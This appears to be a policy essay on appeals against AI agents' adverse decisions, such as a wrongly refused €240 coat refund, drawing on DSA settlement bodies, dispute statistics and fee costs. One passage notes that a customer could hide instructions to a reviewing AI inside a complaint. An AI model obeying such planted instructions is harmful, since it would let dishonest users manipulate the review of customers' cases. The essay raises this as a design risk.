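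Next, the reviewer would check whether the agent had stayed within its mandate. The refusal was within the agent's limit, but the agent could close accounts only when it found return fraud, and a single light parcel with no further checks may not amount to a finding of fraud.

The last check is whether the retailer's rule applies and whether the response was proportionate. The refusal and the account closure should be judged separately, because a customer who sends back the wrong item by accident may deserve no refund but should keep her account. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave the decision-maker's own standards out of their analysis, so their approach would not help someone who thinks a shop should never count four returns in six months against a customer. To address that objection, the law would need to require operators to act proportionately, as the DSA requires of platforms.

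### Running the agent again

If a retailer handles an appeal by giving the same case to the same agent, the result could change for reasons unrelated to the customer's complaint. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a different choice early in a run can lead an agent to open different records. The retailer may also have updated the model or its policy since the first decision.

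The customer's file will also have changed, because the agent recorded suspected fraud and closed her account. On a second run, the agent could treat its own accusation as new evidence against her. A fair test would have to restore the original data and disconnect the payment and email tools so that the agent could not repeat its actions.

Even then, the retailer would learn only how stable the decision was. If the agent refused the refund in all 20 runs, it might have read the wrong warehouse entry each time. If it refused in 11 and paid in nine, the customer lost her money largely by chance. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss disagreement between different models rather than repeated runs of one agent, but their argument also applies here. When equally sound attempts give opposite answers, the operator has little reason to insist on the unfavourable one. If the runs disagree, the case should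 go to a person, who can resolve it by looking at the receipt.

### When agreement becomes routine

Human reviewers can end up approving whatever the agent decided. If the agent was right in 90 out of 100 appealed cases, a reviewer who reads nothing and always agrees will also be right 90 times. A reviewer may need only one click to agree, but has to write an explanation and spend the employer's money to disagree. The AI Act calls the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output "automation bias", and people who oversee high-risk systems are supposed to remain aware of it.

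Awareness alone is a weak safeguard when a reviewer has a long queue of complaints. The retailer could show the reviewer the customer's evidence and the original records first, and reveal the agent's conclusion only after the reviewer has written down what happened. It could also include test cases with known mistakes, since a reviewer who misses most of them is doing little more than signing off on the agent's decisions.

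Reversal rates are a poor substitute for such tests, because a low rate could mean either that the agent is accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions. Setting a target for reversals would only lead reviewers to reverse decisions automatically instead of upholding them automatically.

### A second AI system as the reviewer

The retailer could have a second AI system examine the complaint. The clearest advantage is speed. If an agent cancels a passenger's ticket by mistake, the passenger needs an answer before the plane leaves, and a second system could compare the booking with the passenger's message in seconds. It could also read every line of a long action trace and check refusals that nobody has appealed, even before the customer receives them.

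The argument from consistency is weaker because, although two employees may treat the same receipt differently, an AI system can also give different answers to the same question. The retailer could reduce this variation by having the system answer fixed questions, such as whether the two tracking numbers match. AI could also help people put their case. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak (2025) suggests that language models could let users explain a report in conversation rather than choose from a list of categories, though she warns that this might frustrate some users.

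The main problem with having a second system review an agent's decisions is that both may make the same mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 50 refunds, and the second system catches 90% of the mistakes it can recognise. If it can recognise all 50, five remain. But if 40 of the refusals result from false warehouse entries that both systems use, the second system can recognise only the other ten and catches nine of them, leaving 41 customers without the refunds they were owed.

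Shared training data can have the same effect. EFF cites a 2025 report that found inconsistencies and bias in the labelled data for languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies employed too few annotators who speak them. If two models learned from the same poor examples, both could misunderstand a customer who writes in one of these languages.

It would help if the reviewing AI used another company's model, could not see the first agent's reasoning, and received records directly from the courier. But the retailer would still write the instructions for both systems, so the reviewer would not be independent of it. A dishonest customer could also hide instructions to the AI in a complaint, which would not work on a human reader.

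An AI system should therefore be allowed to accept a complaint about a refund but not to reject one. The retailer loses €240 if the system wrongly accepts, but it can adjust the system, whereas a wrongly rejected customer loses the money without having had any say in how the retailer designed the review. Article 20(6) doesn't distinguish between accepting and rejecting complaints, which is sensible for platforms because restoring a post can harm the person it defames. Agents' decisions need the same caution whenever accepting one person's complaint would hurt somebody else, for example by giving away another passenger's seat.

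### The refused refund on appeal

Suppose the coat customer had a right of appeal and uploaded her posting receipt, which shows a tracking number ending in 318 and a weight of 1.9 kg. A second AI system could immediately find that the tracking number in the warehouse entry ends in 207. Under the rule above, it could pay the €240, reopen her account and delete the fraud record that day. Its reply would only need to explain that the light parcel was not hers and that the retailer had reversed all three measures. An employee should still find out how the wrong parcel was linked to her order, since the same mix-up may have affected another customer.

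The appeal is harder if she has thrown the receipt away. A second AI system that reads the same database will find the same light parcel and have no grounds to accept her complaint, so the case goes to an employee. The employee can ask the courier which parcels it collected from her address and check the warehouse, which should contain a winter coat that does not match any recorded return. If the employee just repeats the weight from the database, the human review will not have helped her, and she will need someone outside the company to ask about the coat.

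## Review by certified settlement bodies

Settlement bodies certified under Article 21 of the DSA give users in disputes with online platforms the outside review that the coat customer lacks. These bodies have now handled enough cases to show what an outside reviewer can check and how often platforms withhold the information the reviewer needs.

### Certification and the choice of body

A national regulator can certify a body based in its country for renewable terms of up to five years. The body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and its members' pay must not depend on who wins. It needs expertise in particular kinds of illegal content or in applying platforms' terms. It must be easy to reach online, settle disputes quickly and cheaply in at least one official EU language, and publish clear and fair rules of procedure. It reports to the regulator every year,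 and the regulator can withdraw the certificate if the body no longer meets the conditions.

A certificate can be narrow. Coimisiún na Meán (2024), the Irish media regulator, certified Appeals Centre Europe only for disputes over the application and enforcement of platforms' terms and conditions. The body can decide whether a photo broke Facebook's nudity rules, but it turns away users who ask whether a post is illegal. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the Act requires "necessary" expertise without saying how much is necessary, and calls for a common standard.

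*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven certified bodies were operating in September 2026. The user alone chooses the body, and the platform may refuse to take part only if a dispute over the same information on the same grounds has already been resolved. Leaving the choice to the user stops a platform from steering complaints to a friendly reviewer. It also gives the bodies, which depend on fees for the cases they handle, a reason to appeal to users.

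The Commission's 2020 draft would have made the rulings binding on platforms. Sullivan and colleagues explain that lawmakers dropped this because they feared that private bodies would take over the work of the courts. Platforms still have a duty to engage in good faith, but the Act doesn't list what they must hand over to fulfil it.

The 90-day time limit starts when the body receives the complaint, and slow replies can use up much of it. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten certified bodies, gives the example of a body that asks a platform to provide information within a week when the platform's standard response time is 28 days. The evidence then arrives after the body has started writing its ruling. Bodies and platforms also have not agreed on a definition of the "highly complex" disputes that may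 take 180 days.

### One dispute from filing to ruling

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes the case of a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed one of the photos, and the photographer filed a dispute in December 2025.

To file, a user creates an account on the Centre's website and completes a short form. Staff check whether they can handle the dispute, then ask the platform for the content and allow it 30 days to respond. If the dispute is about a post the platform left up, they can open the link the user gave them instead. If they still have nothing to review, they can issue a default decision, which is a ruling for the user because the platform did not supply the material.

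In the photographer's case, the reviewers could examine the photo, which showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, in line with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner. The reviewers overturned the removal and recommended restoring the photo for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026. This took somewhat longer than usual. The Centre takes 65 days on average to issue a decision, and Meta then had to act on it.

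Appeals Centre Europe reviews whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes with reference to human rights. Its reviewers could therefore judge the case from the photo and a published rule, without deciding whether Facebook should restrict nudity or finding out how a moderator or a filter had misjudged the photo.

### A year of decisions

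Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes during the year, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It upheld 1,193 platform decisions and overturned 1,714 after reviewing the content. The other 7,378 rulings, 72% of the total, were default decisions. Its overturn rate of 59% therefore covers only the 2,907 disputes in which reviewers saw the disputed content.

| What the platform did | Eligible disputes | Decided on the content | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
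|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Removed the user's post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Suspended the user's account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% | Nearly all other decisions |

The differences between the rows probably have a lot to do with who controls the evidence. Reviewers can often see a post that is still online even if the platform sends them nothing, but a removed post is harder to get. For a suspended account, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, which the user may no longer be able to open the account to find.

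Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post, although the user had supplied all the details the Centre and the platforms had agreed on. In other cases they sent the short biography from the user's profile, which was of little use. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

A default decision counts as a win for the user, even though nobody has examined whether the suspension was justified. The platform can also ignore the decision, as it can any other. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

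### Why the success rates are hard to interpret

User Rights, the Berlin settlement body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. This rate isn't directly comparable with Appeals Centre Europe's 59% because the two bodies count differently. Appeals Centre Europe excludes default decisions, and its rate would be 88% if it included them.

Eder and colleagues report that, among disputes over restricted content where User Rights had expected the platform to provide the content, it had to decide 66% without the necessary information. Nearly all of those rulings favoured the user. User Rights rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review. That figure is the better comparison with the 59%, though the two bodies see different disputes and apply different standards.

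The missing evidence makes it hard to tell how often the platforms were wrong. If the Centre had seen the content in every default case, it would have overturned between 17% of all the decisions it ruled on, had it agreed with the platform each time, and 88%, had it disagreed each time. The cases it did review are a poor guide to the rest, because platforms may have handed over the cases they expected to win or the posts that were easiest to find.

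Self-selection distorts the figures further. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre reviewed, and won 68% of them. If all of these fell within the same year, they made up over a third of the reviewed cases, and the overturn rate without them would be about 54%. The Centre also overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but only 31% of those involving misinformation, so more complaints about misinformation would lower the overall rate even if no platform had improved.

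An outside test can avoid part of this problem by choosing the cases in advance. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, had lawyers check posts and used only those that were very probably illegal, so a platform that kept one up had probably made a mistake. It reported 301 posts to platforms, filed 134 internal complaints and brought 50 cases before four settlement bodies. Fifty cases are too few for reliable success rates, and HateAid presents its results as qualitative patterns.

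The bodies also have an interest in how people read their statistics. A high overturn rate suggests that users need the bodies, and the ODS Network insists that platforms pay for default decisions too. The people who wrote up User Rights' figures work either for User Rights or for Tremau, a company that sells content moderation software.

Platforms dispute the Centre's figures and reject the blame. After the Centre's first report, in October 2025, YouTube said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube also rejected the findings because the Centre had not reviewed all the flagged content, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

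YouTube is right that a default decision doesn't show how good its moderation is, but the complaint is weak because YouTube had withheld most of the content. The privacy problem was also solvable, as the two sides have since reached a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has sent its first cases.

### Disputes about what counts as a dispute

The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission commissioned from outside experts and published on 13 November 2026, concludes that the system is operational and still developing. The system's effectiveness, however, depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, compatible technical systems and cooperation in good faith. The study examines five problem areas, including how settlement bodies and platforms determine which decisions are eligible for review and how they exchange case information.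 It recommends that they move towards shared best practices and cooperate in a more structured way. The experts consulted settlement bodies, platforms and regulators, but did not assess whether any platform had broken the law.

The main disagreement about eligibility is over the word "behaviour". Article 21 covers decisions based on information the user provided, so some platforms refuse to take part, saying they acted on the user's behaviour instead. The ODS Network says this has excluded thousands of cases. It quotes one refusal in which the platform cited "account integrity and authenticity" without naming a post or the specific rule the post broke.

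The Network accepts that some behaviour is outside its members' remit, such as logging in from a blocked device or running several accounts to inflate a post's popularity. But it argues that a suspension for repeated violations rests on the posts that led to each strike, and that impersonation normally involves a misleading name, picture or post. It wants platforms to prove that each case they contest is outside this remit. This is reasonable, because only the platform knows what triggered the suspension.

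Even the Network's position is narrower than Husovec's reading of the Act. Its list of excluded behaviour includes using outside tools to circumvent a platform's security systems. A shopper who loses an account because an AI agent got past a marketplace's bot filter might therefore find that no settlement body will hear the dispute.

If lawmakers gave customers of ordinary businesses the same right of review but kept the words "information provided by" the user, operators could use this argument against nearly every customer. The right would therefore have to depend on what the agent did to the person, regardless of the data it used.

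Platforms also argue that a dispute ends when the restriction does. In one of the ODS Network's examples, a user discussed an election candidate in a post on 25 November. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote, then refused to engage because the restriction had expired. The Network replies that the right to review comes from the decision, not from its continued effect. This argument is even stronger for decisions made by agents. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight booking, the cancellation can't be reversed once the plane has left, but the passenger still needs a finding on whether it was wrong.

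### What a body would need to see

The clothing shop's dispute already falls under Article 21, so it is a good test of whether the current procedure can handle an agent's decision. The ODS Network has drafted lists of what platforms should supply for each type of case. For a marketplace listing, the list includes the description, price, pictures, links, public questions, the seller's profile and the rule the platform applied. All of these would look fine in the shop's case, but the draft list does not include the courier record that caused the removal.

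The body could still request that record, because the Network says its members can ask for more information in individual cases, but it would first have to know the record existed. If the marketplace's statement of reasons mentioned only a "fraudulent offer", the reviewers might compare an innocent-looking listing with the fraud rule and never learn about the parcel.

The coat customer's dispute, if a body could hear it, would require even more.

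| What the reviewer needs | The photographer's dispute | The coat customer's dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The object of the dispute | The photo | The warehouse entry and the returned parcel |
| How the company reached its decision | Rarely needed | The action trace, which shows which records the agent opened |
| The rule | Meta's published nudity policy | The terms of sale and consumer law |
| Limits on who could decide | Rarely needed | The agent's mandate |
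| Data about other people | Possibly the model in the photo | The order that the light parcel really belonged to |
| A source outside the company | The photographer's own copy | The courier's records |

The reviewer would need to read the whole trace only when the cause is unclear, for instance when every record is correct but the agent closed the wrong account.

Some retailers may find this easier than large platforms do. Eder and colleagues note that platforms with separate internal systems can struggle to find the relevant data and assemble an account's enforcement history. A retailer that stores each run under an action number could retrieve the relevant file in seconds. But a small shop that rents its agent from a supplier may have no access to the trace, so its contract would have to guarantee access.

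The operator must also keep the trace long enough. The ODS Network reports that some platforms say data protection law requires them to delete account data after six months. The Network doubts this, noting that platforms count old strikes for much longer. For permanent suspensions, it proposes keeping the evidence for at least 360 days, so that a user can finish the internal appeal first. The same period would suit refunds, but not fraud accusations, which may come to light much later.

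### Which rules the body would apply

Appeals Centre Europe can use a platform's published policies as its standard because users can read them and the platform applies them to everyone. An agent's decision may involve several sets of rules that can lead to different results.

Suppose the retailer's internal policy requires its agent to treat any return under half the expected weight as fraud, and the agent followed that policy correctly. A settlement body applying the terms of sale would still have to find out whether the coat had reached the warehouse.

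Under EU consumer law, if a shopper cancels an online purchase within the 14-day withdrawal period, the retailer can generally withhold the refund until it receives the goods or she proves that she sent them, whichever comes first. The customer's posting receipt could therefore entitle her to the €240 even if the warehouse had lost the coat.

The body should therefore apply the law first and the contract second. It should hold the customer to an internal policy only if she could have read it when she bought the coat. If the agent exceeded its mandate, that is good evidence that something went wrong, but staying within the mandate is no defence, because a retailer can't authorise its agent to break the law.

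This order of rules leaves discretionary decisions, such as closing an account after confirmed fraud, largely to the company. Employers have even more freedom. A settlement body could check whether an AI recruitment agent had misread an applicant's CV or discriminated, but not whether it had picked the best candidate.

The man on the fraud register has no contract with the landlord, so the settlement body could judge the report only against the law. Data protection law generally requires personal data to be accurate, so the body would mainly have to decide whether the report is accurate. Even if the landlord's instructions to the agent explained the mistake, they could not justify leaving a false accusation in place.

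### Expertise

A consumer dispute body would be a more natural choice for refunds, since a body that is good at judging hate speech may know nothing about returned parcels. According to the Council of the European Union, the existing directive on consumer dispute bodies covers disputes between consumers and traders over goods and services, and sets minimum quality standards. These bodies already deal with contracts and consumer law, but their staff would have to learn how to examine an agent's records.

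Judging whether a trace is complete and reliable takes technical skill, and not every small settlement body could employ an engineer. Regulators could maintain a shared list of technical assessors for difficult cases, while the bodies' lawyers handle cases where a tracking number is enough to settle the dispute.

Certification would carry over well, because regulators already certify bodies for particular areas. One body might specialise in retail and another in recruitment. In its *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement Guidance and Application Form* (2024), Coimisiún na Meán asks applicants about their decision-making framework and rules of procedure. For agents' decisions, a regulator could also test applicants by giving them several invented traces, including one in which the agent opened the wrong order, and seeing whether they find the mistake.

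### Inspecting confidential evidence

An operator has legitimate reasons to keep some of the evidence from the customer. The light parcel belongs to another shopper, the fraud score may reveal how to cheat, and the agent's instructions may contain business secrets. The body should still be able to see the evidence, but these reasons affect what it can pass on to the customer.

The ODS Network argues that the duty of good faith in Article 21 gives platforms a legal basis for sharing personal data with a settlement body. Under its proposal, a body that wants more personal data explains why it needs the data and declares them necessary for the dispute. The platform relies on that declaration and sends as little data as possible. The Network also opposes letting platforms require a confidentiality agreement before they cooperate, since a company could use the negotiations to delay every case.

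A retailer outside the DSA cannot rely on such a duty. It might rely on its legitimate interest in resolving the dispute, but it would have to weigh that interest against the other shopper's privacy and could easily decide to send nothing. Any law that extended outside review to agents' decisions should therefore require operators to disclose the relevant records to the settlement body.

The amount of access could depend on the evidence. The retailer could replace the other shopper's name with a code, because the reviewer needs to know only that the parcel belonged to a different order. A technical assessor could inspect the fraud rules on the retailer's system without taking a copy, and would tell the body whether the score had used the wrong parcel without disclosing how the formula weights each return.

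The customer must still be able to respond to the facts used against her. The body could give her the light parcel's tracking number but withhold the sender's name. If the retailer won't let her know a fact even in summary, the body should disregard it. Otherwise she could lose because of an accusation that she might have disproved by emailing the courier.

### When the operator sends nothing

Settlement bodies would be tempted to issue default decisions in disputes over agents, because operators would have more information to hand over and more excuses for withholding it. Such decisions would protect customers from having to prove what only the retailer can know. But platforms have already shown that a company may prefer to lose by default, and a retailer might well do the same to avoid revealing how its agent works.

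The body would do better to assume that the withheld fact favours the customer and decide the rest of the case on that basis. If the retailer refuses to produce the warehouse entry, the body should assume that the light parcel was not hers. The only remaining evidence of fraud would then be four returns in six months, which is plainly too little. She would receive a ruling with reasons, which Eder and colleagues consider useful to people deciding whether to go to court.

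The body should also seek evidence it can get without the operator's help, as Appeals Centre Europe does when it opens a user's link. For example, the courier can confirm which parcel it collected from the customer.

This is especially important when a ruling could harm somebody else. If the landlord ignores a complaint from the man on the fraud register, automatically ruling for the man would be risky, because the report might be true and other landlords may rely on it. The body could instead compare the date of birth on his identity card with the one in the register. If the register has no date of birth, the body should ask what other evidence links the report to him, since a shared name is not enough.

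## Volume, fees and the limits of case-by-case review

A reviewer can quickly compare the date of birth on an identity card with the one in a fraud register, but somebody has to pay the reviewer. In disputes with online platforms, the DSA puts nearly all of this cost on the platform. A business whose AI agent takes a million adverse actions a year would need to know how much the same rule would cost and how many of the agent's mistakes the rule would correct.

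### Who pays under Article 21(5)

A platform that loses before a settlement body pays for the dispute. Article 21(5) implies that a platform that wins may have to pay too, because it says that losing users normally do not have to reimburse fees the platform "paid or is to pay". The fees must be reasonable and no higher than the body's costs, and the body must tell users what they are or how it sets them.

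Fees vary considerably. ADR Center's *Service Fees*, the price list of an Italian settlement body, sets €500 for a standard decision needing up to two hours' work and up to €1,500 for a complex one. The platform pays €250 if it reverses its decision or settles before the ruling, but owes the full fee even if it never responds. Appeals Centre Europe charges platforms €95 per case, according to heise online.

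The Act lets bodies charge users a nominal fee, but Sullivan and colleagues report that all eleven are now free for users. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it, and ADR Center dropped a planned €10 fee. Hungary's body did charge about €10, until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026. The official reason was better access, but two other bodies also accepted disputes in Hungarian. Since users choose the body, one that charges them will tend to lose cases to free ones.

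### The experiment behind the fee rule

Some experimental evidence supported making platforms pay for their mistakes. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) describes a game that 148 students played at Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2018 and 2019. In each pair, one student acted as a platform and the other as a user whose post had been reported.

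The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through. Answering "yes" removed the post, which cost its author four tokens. Wrongly leaving a post up raised the platform player's risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds by ten percentage points. Wrongful removals carried no such risk, so removing posts when in doubt was the safest choice. The author had longer to study the maze and could pay two tokens to object, but the objection had only a 25% chance of reaching the platform player, who could then reject it.

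About half of the students later played with a dispute body, which an author could pay five tokens to use after an objection had failed. The body was a computer program that always ruled correctly and enforced its rulings automatically. Authors who won got their post back and received eight tokens from the platform player, and those who lost forfeited their five. Fiala and Husovec chose these amounts so that complaining was profitable only for authors who were reasonably sure they were right.

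With the dispute body, 75% of cases ended with the correct result, compared with 58% without it. Authors objected to 44% of removals when the dispute body was available and 12% when it was not. The platform players earned less and the authors earned more, but their combined earnings did not change significantly.

Most of the improvement came from the body's rulings. The platform players' first decisions were wrong 42% of the time without the body and 37% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. These first decisions became significantly more accurate only on easy mazes. The prospect of outside review therefore did little to improve decisions in hard cases unless someone used it.

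The DSA kept the outside body but changed most of the features that produced this result:

| Feature | Experiment | DSA in practice |
|---|---|---|
| User loses | User forfeits five tokens | User normally pays nothing |
| Platform loses | Platform pays eight tokens | Platform pays the body's fee and the user's expenses |
| Platform wins | Platform pays nothing | Platform usually still pays the body's fee |
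| Effect of the ruling | Binding and immediate | Not binding |
| Accuracy of the ruling | Always correct | The body can make mistakes or lack the evidence |

Balkinization's *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) argued that platforms would invest in avoiding wrongful removals if those removals cost them money. But a platform that pays the same fee whether it wins or loses is charged for every dispute, even when it made no mistake. It can save money by moderating better, which gives fewer users a reason to complain, but also by making settlement bodies hard to find.

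### Quality or quantity

Sullivan and colleagues argue that a fee structure intended to improve quality now encourages quantity instead. Users risk nothing by filing a weak complaint, and the dispute bodies earn more when they handle more cases. The three write from the perspective of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of online platforms, so they represent the platforms, which pay the fees. They call for empirical research before the flaw becomes fatal.

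Four months earlier, in May 2026, the settlement bodies' ODS Network had argued that national regulators should judge whether fees are reasonable, and that platforms should not reopen the question in every case. It saw no worrying pattern of abuse in the disputes received so far, and said that many complaints from one person are not in themselves abuse. The Network's members depend on these fees for income, so they have an interest in the answer too. The European Commission's outside study in November listed fees among the system's five problem areas.

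Sullivan and colleagues are right that lawmakers enacted something quite different from what Fiala and Husovec tested. It is less clear that free access has produced mostly bad complaints. Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than half of the decisions it could examine, which would be surprising if most of those complaints were hopeless. But Eder and colleagues report that User Rights declared about half of the cases it received inadmissible, and a small fee might have made some of those complainants check the rules first.

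Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish body that opened on 8 September, announced that platforms would pay for decisions that went against them. This fee rule is closer to the experiment, and it conflicts with Sullivan and colleagues' statement that platforms pay at every body whatever the result. The rule rewards a platform for being right, but a body that earns money only when users win has a financial reason to rule for them, even if its reviewers are paid the same either way.

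Large operators could pay a fixed annual contribution to fund the bodies that review disputes over AI agents' decisions. An operator that lost a dispute would also pay a surcharge into a common fund rather than to the body that ruled against it. Mistakes would then cost the operator money, but the body would not gain financially from finding them.

### What a million decisions would cost

Suppose a large retailer's AI agent takes one million adverse actions a year, mostly refused refunds. Every input below is invented except the fee, which is ADR Center's price for a standard decision.

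| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Adverse actions a year | 1,000,000 |
| Share that customers appeal | 2% |
| Time an employee spends on each appeal | 20 minutes |
| Cost of an employee's hour | €40 |
| Hours an employee works in a year | 1,600 |
| Share of appeals that go to a settlement body | 1% |
| Fee per outside case | €500 |

Customers file 20,000 appeals, which take about 6,670 hours to review. The retailer needs just over four full-time reviewers, who cost about €267,000. Another 200 cases go to a settlement body and cost €100,000 in fees. The total is about €367,000, or 37 cents per adverse action. At Appeals Centre Europe's €95 per case, the fees would be €19,000.

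A large retailer could afford this. Businesses have also managed far more disputes. *Online Dispute Resolution* reports that eBay's system for buyers and sellers once handled sixty million claims a year.

But the result depends heavily on the 2%. Fiala and Husovec cite earlier research, mostly on copyright, in which people whose content was removed often contested less than 1% of removals, even though the error rate was clearly higher. People may not know that they can complain, may expect to lose, or may not think the matter is worth the effort. The last reason would largely disappear if customers had AI agents of their own, which could notice the refusal in the customer's inbox, write the appeal, attach the posting receipt and take the case to a settlement body if the retailer said no.

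| Scenario | Appeals | Reviewers | Staff cost | Outside cases | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% appealed, 1% of those go outside | 20,000 | 4 | €0.27 million | 200 | €0.1 million | €0.37 million |
| 10% appealed, 1% go outside | 100,000 | 21 | €1.33 million | 1,000 | €0.5 million | €1.83 million |
| 50% appealed, 1% go outside | 500,000 | 104 | €6.67 million | 5,000 | €2.5 million | €9.17 million |
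| 50% appealed, 20% go outside | 500,000 | 104 | €6.67 million | 100,000 | €50 million | €56.67 million |

The last row is the most worrying, because an assistant that files appeals automatically may well continue after the first rejection. Reviewing an appeal internally costs about €13 in staff time, so the total in €500 fees exceeds total staff costs once more than about 2.7% of appeals go to an outside dispute body. ADR Center might also treat a long action trace as technical evidence and charge its higher rate.

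At these fees, the retailer would often do better to give in. If the coat customer's dispute has reached the settlement body and the retailer refunds her €240 before the ruling, it also owes the reduced fee of €250, or €490 in all. If it defends the refusal and wins, it pays €500. If it loses, it pays €740, including the refund. Giving in is therefore cheapest even for a retailer that is certain to win. Honest customers would get their money quickly, but dishonest customers would soon learn that they too could get refunds by filing disputes.

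### Complaints filed by customers' agents

The DSA's main protection against misuse of the complaint system is Article 23. It requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must assess each case individually. Under Recital 63, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson can see, without any substantive analysis, that it is baseless.

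A similar rule would help the retailer against one person who sends the same baseless complaint every day. It would do little about half a million customers whose assistants each file one appeal, because none of them complains frequently. Most of the appeals would also not be manifestly unfounded, since an assistant can easily write a plausible paragraph about a lost parcel. The Act's rule also covers only notices and internal complaints. The ODS Network points out that, for settlement bodies, the Act mentions abuse only where a user has manifestly acted in bad faith.

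Banning automated complaints would be a mistake, since the same software would help people who lack the skill or time to write a good complaint themselves. It would also be odd to let a retailer refuse refunds automatically while requiring its customers to object by hand. The retailer could instead ask everyone who appeals for something specific, such as a receipt or the fact they dispute. It could also group appeals that raise the same point, and let a second AI system accept the clearly valid ones and pass the rest to employees.

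A deposit could discourage users from taking weak cases further. CCIA Europe's *Implementation of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2024) proposes a small fee that users get back if their claim is legitimate. Fiala and Husovec suggest that calling the fee a deposit might strengthen its effect, though they did not test this.

If €240 were at stake and the refundable deposit were €5, an assistant that considers only the money would file any claim with more than about a 2% chance of success. A deposit of €24 would raise that threshold to about 9%, but €24 is a lot for somebody who has just lost a week's grocery money. The deposit should therefore rise with the sum in dispute and be waived for people on low incomes. Nobody should have to pay a deposit to contest an accusation of fraud, because the person accused did not choose to have the dispute.

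### Why a small shop needs a different arrangement

On average, the platform model looks affordable even for a small business. At the rates in the first scenario, a shop whose agent takes 500 adverse actions a year would receive ten appeals a year and have an outside case about once a decade.

A small shop would need an appeals system before the first complaint arrived, access to its supplier's logs of the agent's actions, and someone able to read them. The owner may be the only employee and may have written the policy the customer objects to. The costs are also unpredictable. If the shop earns €20 on each coat, a €500 fee for a standard ruling takes the profit from 25 coats, and a €1,500 fee for a complex one takes the profit from 75. A single customer whose AI assistant keeps filing complaints could cause several such cases in a month.

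Copying the DSA's exemption for small firms would be a poor solution, because a two-person letting agency can rent the same software as a national chain and put someone on the same fraud register.

A better solution would be to share the costs. The company that supplies the agent could build the complaint form and the trace export once for all its customers. Small operators could pay a few euros a month into a fund that covers outside cases, but they would still have to answer complaints and correct mistakes. Operators that lose unusually often should pay more, so that careful operators don't subsidise careless ones.

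### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Even an affordable appeals system may correct only a small share of an agent's mistakes. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022) argues more broadly in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors is too limited a way to govern platform moderation, because the key decisions come earlier and affect the whole system. Pluralistic (2022), summarising the argument, adds that stories about individual appeals don't show which kinds of speech a platform is suppressing or promoting overall.

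For the retailer, the earlier decisions include which records the agent may rely on, what confidence level it must reach before refusing a refund, and whether anybody checks the warehouse scales. Customers don't appeal against these decisions because each customer sees only their own refusal.

A simple calculation supports Douek's argument. Suppose the retailer wrongly takes 50,000 of its million adverse actions, an error rate of 5%. If half of the 20,000 appeals are justified and the reviewers decide every one correctly, they correct 10,000 mistakes and leave 40,000 people without a remedy. Customers who appeal are also likely to be more confident and to have lost more, so a fault that mainly affects people who read the local language poorly could go unnoticed for years.

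Douek would put more of the effort into preventing mistakes. A review of the article in Jotwell describes this approach as collaborative governance, in which a regulator supervises how an organisation works before something goes wrong. For example, a regulator could require the retailer to test its agent on past returns before using it and to have someone other than the agent's developers approve its fraud threshold.

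### Why individuals still need a right to appeal

Customers still need a right to appeal, because prevention will not remove every mistake. If the retailer halves its agent's error rate next year, the coat customer will still be €240 short and have a fraud record. She has a claim to her money whether or not her complaint improves the system.

Review also has purposes besides correcting errors. Verfassungsblog (2024) quotes a list by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price of purposes for involving humans in automated decisions, including giving reasons that make a decision more legitimate, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and making clear who is responsible. A customer accused of fraud may care about all of these even if the accusation is correct.

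Eder and De Gregorio (2024), in *A New Animal Joins the Circus*, argue that regulators need not choose between individual remedies and supervision of the whole system. They expect settlement bodies to make different mistakes from platforms, because advertising revenue does not influence the bodies' decisions. They also want the bodies to publish detailed data that would help identify systemic risks. Eder co-founded the settlement body User Rights, so he benefits if regulators accept this argument, but the DSA does combine the two approaches. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including how their moderation affects those risks. Eder and colleagues point out that the Act lists carrying out settlement bodies' decisions as a possible way to reduce these risks. The retailer has no such duty under the DSA, so a law that gave its customers only a right of appeal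 would leave out supervision of the whole system.

Eder and colleagues also suggest that platforms study trends in the rulings to find policies that moderators apply inconsistently or automated thresholds that need adjusting. This works only if the rulings explain what went wrong. A default decision shows that the platform sent nothing, which is of little use to an engineer looking for a fault.

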